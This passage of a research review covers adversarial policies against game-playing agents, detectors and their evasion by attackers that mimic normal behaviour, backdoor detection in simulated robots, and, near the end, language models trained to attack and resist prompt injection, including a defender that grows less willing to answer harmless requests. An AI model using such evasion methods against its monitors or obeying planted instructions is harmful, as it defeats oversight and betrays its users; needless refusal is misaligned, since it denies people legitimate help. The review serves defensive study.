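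Late alarms make switching less worthwhile. If the runner is already falling in half the games where the detector correctly raises an alarm, switching gains only about 0.43 on average against the adversary, and the threshold for switching rises from 27% to 42%. The runner should then ignore alarms even when 5% of blockers are adversarial. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but makes late ones more common. In Go, an alarm based on KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances would often come only one move before the capture.

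### Opponents that know about the switch

Someone who knows about the detector can design an opponent that plays normally at first and attacks later. This leaves less time to attack, but a short attack may be enough if the runner falls quickly.

An opponent can also trigger the detector on purpose. A blocker could lie down just long enough to make the runner mask its view of the blocker, then get up and play normally. If it recovers in time, it should win about 78% of games because the runner can't see it. A normal blocker wins only 47% against the ordinary runner, so the opponent gains almost as much from causing a false alarm as the original adversary did from its attack.

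A fixed detector and two fixed policies form one larger fixed policy, whose actions depend on the game so far. An attacker can train against this larger policy in the same way as against the original victim. The masked runner's 99% win rate is weak evidence of how well the larger policy would resist such an attack, because the adversary in that test had trained only against the ordinary runner.

### Recognising a known strategy

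Researchers in opponent modelling have studied a broader version of this problem, in which an agent has to work out which of many strategies it is facing. In Bayesian policy reuse, the agent starts with a library of opponent strategies and a trained response to each. It gives each strategy τ a probability and updates this after each new piece of evidence x:

P(τ | x) ∝ P(τ) · P(x | τ)

It then chooses the response with the best expected score. The alarm calculation above is this method with a library of only two strategies.

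To detect an adversarial opponent, an agent can use its reward, the opponent's behaviour or both. According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a deep-learning version of the method uses both. Reward alone helps little against the humanoid adversary, because the agent learns the result only when the game ends.

An opponent may also change strategy partway through. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) continuously tracks how badly the assumed strategy predicts the opponent's behaviour. When the error grows too large, the agent switches to the response for the strategy that now seems most likely. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) deals with opponents that themselves use Bayesian policy reuse. Its agent can also learn a new response when it meets a strategy outside its library.

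A new adversary will usually be outside the library, and the agent may keep losing while it learns a response. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that most of these methods respond optimally only to the opponents they target and offer no guarantee against others. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that even when the opponent's strategy never changes, existing methods don't guarantee that the agent's model will approach it, however many games the agent observes. Ganzfried's own method does guarantee this if the observations are informative enough.

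### Limiting the cost of a wrong guess

Poker researchers usually do the opposite, building an agent that plays close to a Nash equilibrium by default and deviates only to exploit an opponent that seems weak. The agent is at risk when it tries to exploit a weakness that isn't there, but overlooking a real one only means smaller winnings.

A restricted Nash response limits this danger. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the agent assumes that the opponent follows the agent's model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against the agent. The restricted response to a model of the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock depends on p.

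| Confidence in the model, p | Restricted response | Gain per round if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each shape a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The strategy in the middle row achieves two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. Choosing at random between the equilibrium and always playing paper is a worse compromise, because it gains 0.125 a round with an exploitability of 0.5. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) extends restricted responses to games too large to solve in full.

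Safe exploitation removes the risk altogether by staking only what the opponent has already given away. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) credits the idea to Ganzfried and Sandholm, who call the opponent's giveaways gifts. One version keeps an account k, which starts at zero. In each round, the agent may use any policy μ with an exploitability of at most k. When the opponent plays b, the account becomes

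k + V(μ, b) − v

The agent can't do worse than v − k in that round, so the account never goes below zero and the agent's expected total is always at least what equilibrium play would have guaranteed.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can't give the agent gifts to risk later, because equilibrium play breaks even against every strategy. Suppose there were a fourth option, forfeiting, that lost a point to rock, paper or scissors. If the opponent forfeited once, the agent could then play paper for one round and risk only the point it had gained.

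All of this requires a default policy that is close to an equilibrium, and researchers have no proven policy of this kind for full-size Go or the humanoid games. A Go program could respond to a suspicious opponent by searching more deeply, without hurting its ordinary play. That would stop the atari and stall adversaries most of the time, but it would help much less against the big adversary, which Tseng and colleagues found could still win most of its games against a deep search.

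### Poker agents that check their own risk

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tests an agent that limits its risk even against an opponent that adapts. The main test game is six-card Leduc poker. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in various situations, such as holding a particular card and facing a raise. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as a weakness only when the evidence is strong. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent has at most a 5% chance of wrongly identifying even one weakness in a fixed opponent over a whole session.

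The agent then computes a restricted response and calculates its exploitability exactly before using it. It rejects any policy that could lose more than 0.15 chips a hand on average, relative to equilibrium play. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss past this limit, even if the opponent knows the agent's current policy.

Against 24 flawed opponents, the agent won an average of 0.209 chips a hand by the end of 800 hands. An agent that mixed equilibrium play with a full best response to the same model won slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

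Li and Huang also tried opponents designed to deceive the agent. One played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to it, while a version without the limit lost 1.25. Another opponent played the equilibrium for 400 hands before deviating, which delayed detection but did no harm because the agent was still playing its equilibrium policy. In all 12,000 hands of these tests in Leduc, the agent's expected losses stayed within the calculated limits.

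However, the agent is slow to act. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the usual 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each situation. The agent exploited only one of 12 subtly flawed opponents in 800 hands and seven in 5,000. A humanoid runner that needed this much evidence would fall long before it switched to its masked policy.

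### Faster detection, weaker tests

The agent in *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reacts faster by comparing the opponent's recent actions with the opponent's longer record. If the two differ too much, the agent returns to its near-equilibrium default. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

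The detector's scores ranged from 0.856 against an opponent that changed gradually to 0.902 against one that set a trap by playing one way and then switching. After the trap, the agent took about 12 hands to start outperforming its default again, compared with 22.5 for the best search-based method. Without the detector, the agent's loss against its worst opponent nearly tripled.

The agent also has a fixed total budget B for departing from its default over the whole session. If results range from −U to U, its expected result against any given opponent can differ from the default's by at most U√(2B). With B = 0.02, for instance, the difference is at most a fifth of U. This limits how much an opponent can gain by repeating the same trap. But Hu and colleagues fixed the timing of every change in advance, so none of the opponents adjusted its play to avoid the detector.

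Two other poker agents from 2026 use transformers to learn an opponent's habits from earlier hands. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports that its agent averaged 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play against 12 flawed opponents. The agent did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play against an opponent that called slightly too often, and 0.050 worse against an equilibrium player. The paper leaves opponents that change strategy during a match to future work.

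In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent that won about 1 big blind per hand from weak Leduc players, twice as much as a similar agent that could not see previous hands. The agent trained partly against old versions of itself, which could adapt, but the weak players in the main tests followed fixed policies. Neither paper's main results include an adversary trained against the finished agent.

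### A detector for simulated robots

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a detector for backdoors in some of the same robot games that Gleave and colleagues attacked. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during the victim's training, so that the victim fails when its opponent makes a particular series of moves. An ordinary adversarial policy doesn't require tampering with the victim's training, so these results may not carry over to it.

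Guo and Huang fitted a statistical model to 20,000 normal games. The model's uncertainty rises when the victim's observations and actions differ from those in the normal games, and their detector uses this uncertainty as its warning score. The detector's AUROC was 0.896 in *You Shall Not Pass* and 0.881 in humanoid sumo.

These scores are for single time steps. In a separate test on two Atari games, where the attacker altered the image instead, the detector caught 75% to 80% of the affected steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. A normal game of 200 steps would therefore produce about 20 false alarms, so a practical system would have to combine evidence from several steps. Combining evidence takes time, and the detector relies partly on the victim's own actions, so the victim may already be failing by the time the system raises an alarm.

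Guo and Huang also tested an attacker that knew about the detector and made the planted behaviour look as normal as possible. With the usual 20% of training data tampered with, the backdoor no longer worked. With more than 40%, it began to work, but the victim became worse at ordinary play and the warning score again rose well above normal. This is encouraging for defence against backdoors, but an attacker using an adversarial policy doesn't have to alter the victim, so it would not face the same trade-off.

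### Attackers that try to look normal

Liu and colleagues point out that the original humanoid attack is easy to spot even in still images. They made it less conspicuous by letting the adversary choose only a fraction ε of the opponent's actions. In simulated sumo, they report that the opponent behaved much less unusually than under an unrestricted attack with the same win rate.

They also proved a limit on how unusual the game can look. Take the share of time the game spends in each state with and without the attack, and add up the differences over all states. The total can range from 0 to 2, and it is at most

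2γε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, an adversary that controls 0.1% of actions can change the total by no more than about 0.2. At 1% control the limit is 1.98, which rules out almost nothing. The proof therefore guarantees that an attack is hard to notice only when the adversary acts very rarely, although real attacks may be less visible than the limit allows.

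Attackers become less effective when they try to look normal. In Liu and colleagues' sumo experiments, an adversary with 30% control did much worse against an undefended victim than one with full control. A detector can therefore reduce the damage without flagging an attack, if it forces attackers to hold back.

An attacker can also train against the detector, with a penalty whenever the detector's warning score rises. Developers can prepare for this by treating the choice of detector as a game against an attacker who adapts to it. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020) did this for data theft from a computer, with a cap on false alarms. An attacker could get 50% more data past the best conventional detector than past the one designed this way. A comparable experiment for the humanoid games would train adversaries both to beat the runner and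 to keep the runner's activations looking normal.

### Victims that change after release

All these attacks are easier because the victim stays fixed while the attacker trains. A developer could remove that advantage by changing the victim during deployment. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trained a master policy to switch between two sub-policies, one meant for normal conditions and one for attacks on the agent's observations. In one test, the master policy picked the wrong sub-policy at first, but the sub-policies kept learning and adapted to the attack.

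*SUB-PLAY* (2024) tested whether changing the victims' policies protects them from adversarial policies in a simulated chase between groups of agents. In one defense, the victims drew their policy from a prepared set. This changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% when the attacker could train against the whole set. When the attacker had access to only a third of the policies, the attack became about 13% less effective on average across 30 settings, though it became more effective in a few. Continually fine-tuning the victims also had little effect, probably because each new policy stayed close to the old one.

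Larger updates might disrupt an attack more, but the developer would have to check each new version for faults before releasing it. The attacker can also keep training. Tseng and colleagues' "continuous" adversary trained against successive KataGo releases and could still beat the last of them.

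## Do the findings hold beyond two-player zero-sum games?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from two-player zero-sum games. When an agent has a partner or several rivals, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum score. Adversarial attacks still work in these games, but training against them can backfire, because an adversary trained only to lower the victim's score may do so by lowering both players' scores.

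### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

Equilibrium play protects a player in a two-player zero-sum game, but not when the players have to cooperate. Suppose two people must carry a table through one of two doors, left or right. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. If one has learned the left equilibrium and the other has learned the right one, they can't get the table through either door.

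It also disappears with three players, even if the points always add up to zero. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. At one equilibrium, everyone chooses at random and breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two players agree to always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of one point a round, which the other two split.

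Equilibria are also harder to find. *SUB-PLAY* reports that even approximating one in a competition between many agents is at least as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for which no efficient method is known.

A cautious player can still treat everyone else as a single hostile opponent and choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, but that policy may be useless in a cooperative game.

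### When the adversary sabotages itself

The table gives the score both players receive in a version of the door game. The partner can also block the doorway, and the victim can stay out and leave the partner to carry a few small things alone.

| Victim | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Goes right | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stays out | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

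An ordinary adversary tries to minimise the victim's score, so it blocks, even though blocking lowers the adversary's own score just as much. The victim's best response is to stay out. Neither then has a reason to change, so training stops there. The victim's worst-case score is now as high as possible, but with a willing partner it scores 0.2 when it could score 1.

The first two rows follow an example from Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, who call this behaviour self-sabotage. They require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might play. If ν is the victim's policy, μ the adversary's and U the victim's expected reward, the adversary's problem becomes

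minimise U(μ, ν) over μ, where μ is a best response to some policy ν′

The policy ν′ need not be the victim's. The adversary can no longer block, because going left or right scores more against every possible victim. It can still go right, because that is the best response to someone who goes right, so it can still punish a victim that always goes left. That victim can improve by sometimes going right. It does best by choosing each door half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

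In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because an adversary that minimises the victim's reward is already playing a best response to the victim.

A rational adversary can still bully its victim. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and driving straight is the best response to someone who swerves. An adversary that always drives straight is therefore rational. In Lauffer and colleagues' version, the victim loses one point against this adversary if it swerves and ten if it crashes, so it learns to swerve every time.

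### Training rational adversaries

It is hard to check directly whether a neural network is a best response to anything, so Lauffer and colleagues give the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward with the manipulator. The manipulator calculates how changes in its own play would alter the adversary's next few learning steps, and steers the adversary towards habits that earn reward in training but hurt the victim later.

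They tested this method, rational policy gradient, in small payoff tables, the cooperative card game Hanabi, the kitchen game *Overcooked* and a coin-collecting game called STORM. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary went counterclockwise, which is also sensible if both cooks do it.

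In STORM, two players collect red and green coins and score when they meet and show the same colour. In the attack experiments, neither player could see where the other was. Lauffer and colleagues froze each victim and trained three kinds of adversary against it. The third kind looks for behaviour that makes the victim score badly but lets another agent, trained alongside the adversary, score well, which shows that the victim could have done better.

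| Victim's training | Score at end of training | With ordinary adversary | With rational adversary | With rational adversary seeking avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against ordinary adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against rational adversary seeking avoidable failures | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

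The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so every victim scored zero with it, and a victim trained against it learned nothing useful. Training against rational adversaries worked much better, and training against one kind of rational attack also protected victims against the other. These adversaries trained against finished victims, so the test meets the standard set earlier for a hardened victim, though in a very small game. As in Go, the agent in the self-play row looked robust until it faced a better attack.

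Self-sabotage can also spoil a population of training partners. One method seeks variety by training pairs of agents to do well together but badly with members of other pairs. In the same kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others, mainly because they blocked the plate dispenser when paired with an agent from another pair. With manipulators, the agents scored 240 with both their own partners and others, which suggests that the kitchen allows little real variety.

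Adding manipulators made this method about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that training always produces a rational adversary.

### Attacks on teams

In the chases in *SUB-PLAY*, the victims are a team of predators, and the adversary controls a team of faster prey. The teams' interests are opposed, but the adversary often can't see all the predators, which makes a good response harder to learn.

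The attack divides the problem by how many predators a prey can see. With three predators there are four cases, from none visible to all three, and each gets its own policy. Some cases come up rarely, so the policies share experience from similar cases.

The table shows results for two prey and three predators when the attacker failed to see each predator a quarter of the time.

| Prey | Episodes in which predators caught prey | Collisions per episode |
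|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-coded policy | 90% | 12.6 |
| Self-play | 92% | 14.3 |
| Ordinary adversary | 78% | 7.8 |
| Adversary with separate policies | 58% | 3.1 |

Even prey that could never see the predators reduced the catch rate to 64%. These prey typically fled to the edge of the map at full speed and stayed there. Across all settings, the attack cut a combined measure of catches and collisions to between 52% and 59% of its level against the hand-coded prey.

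The adversary had evidently learned to escape from its particular victims, much as the cyclic adversary learned to beat KataGo but not people. If it were just better at escaping in general, hand-coded predators should have caught it less often than the hand-coded prey, which only move in straight lines until they hit something. Instead, they caught the adversary in 31% of episodes and the prey in 26%.

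Five rounds of adversarial retraining did not stop the attacks. Switching between several victim policies helped only when the attacker could not train against all of them.

### Exploiters against a learning rule

A victim that keeps learning during play can still be exploitable. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained such a victim for repeated two-player, two-action games. After each 20-round match, a network reads the agent's record of the match and decides how to change its policy. The rule for changing the policy stays fixed after training, so an exploiter can learn to take advantage of it.

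Lee and colleagues trained the rule to resist exploiters in six rounds. In each round, they froze the rule, trained a new exploiter to earn as much as possible against it, and then trained the rule against a mix of exploiters, copies of itself and other opponents. After the last round, they trained new exploiters against the finished rule for twice as long as the earlier ones.

Exploitability here is the exploiter's average reward minus what a standard strategy earned against the same rule. The standard strategy was random play in matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, it was tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

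| Game | Before exploiter training | After exploiter training | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | 10 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | 3 of 5 |

The clear improvement was in matching pennies, which is zero-sum. The change in the prisoner's dilemma could easily be chance, though the rule was already fairly hard to exploit there. The hardened rule also had more than twice as much total training, so the exploiters may not account for all of the improvement in matching pennies.

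This measure has a more basic problem in chicken, where a more exploitable rule can score higher. A rule trained on chicken had an exploitability of 0.885, compared with 0.020 for one trained on the prisoner's dilemma, yet it earned 2.1 points a round in a tournament while the other rule earned 1.8. It gave way to opponents that insisted on driving straight, which rewarded them but avoided crashes. Against one such opponent it earned 0.98 a round, while the less exploitable rule earned 0.11. Unlike in a zero-sum game, limiting the opponent's gains and protecting the victim's own score are different goals here, so a developer has to choose between them.

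### Language models as attacker and defender

Some developers now train language models in a similar game. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the planted instructions, and the defender earns one if it ignores them and finishes its original task.

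The second half of the defender's reward matters because a model rewarded only for resisting could refuse to do anything, like the victim that stays out of the doorway. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between training an attacker to get harmful answers out of a small open model and training that model to resist. To keep the model from refusing everything, they mix harmless requests into its training and reward helpful answers to them.

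Several patterns from Go and the robots recur. When GPT-Red's training included only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw their attacker's methods become less varied, and suspect that this left the defender weak against unfamiliar styles of attack. When both sides started untrained, the defender got ahead too easily, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Starting with a trained attacker produced a safer defender on average, which fits the suspicion that the Go victims learned little from weak adversaries.

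The defender trained against Bullwinkel and colleagues' larger attacker also became somewhat less useful for ordinary requests, answering 89% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99%. Its general knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed.

However, training made progress rather than just cycling through the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues played attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, and later attackers did better against almost all of the defenders.

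Neither study's main tests used an attacker trained against the finished defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues used fixed collections of attacks, and on one the attack success rate fell from 86% to 21%. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then had GPT-Red attack the finished model in a simulated exercise, where under 4% of attempts succeeded. This is a harder test than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could query the model and revise each attack. But GPT-Red's weights stayed fixed, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on its attacks. In Go, the final victim of the nine rounds could also beat the original cyclic adversary, until that adversary trained further.

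### What remains untested

Attacks on teams also require little training. Training the prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators. Tseng and colleagues measured how much more training an attack needs after a defence in Go, but none of these studies did, so it is unclear whether a larger population of partners or attackers would prevent attacks in these games or only delay them, as it did in Laser Tag.

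The cooperative experiments also ran far fewer rounds than the nine in Go. A comparable test would repeatedly harden a strong team player against rational adversaries, then train new adversaries against the final version. For language models, the missing step is to resume training the attacker against the finished defender and report how much computation the attacker needs to start winning again.
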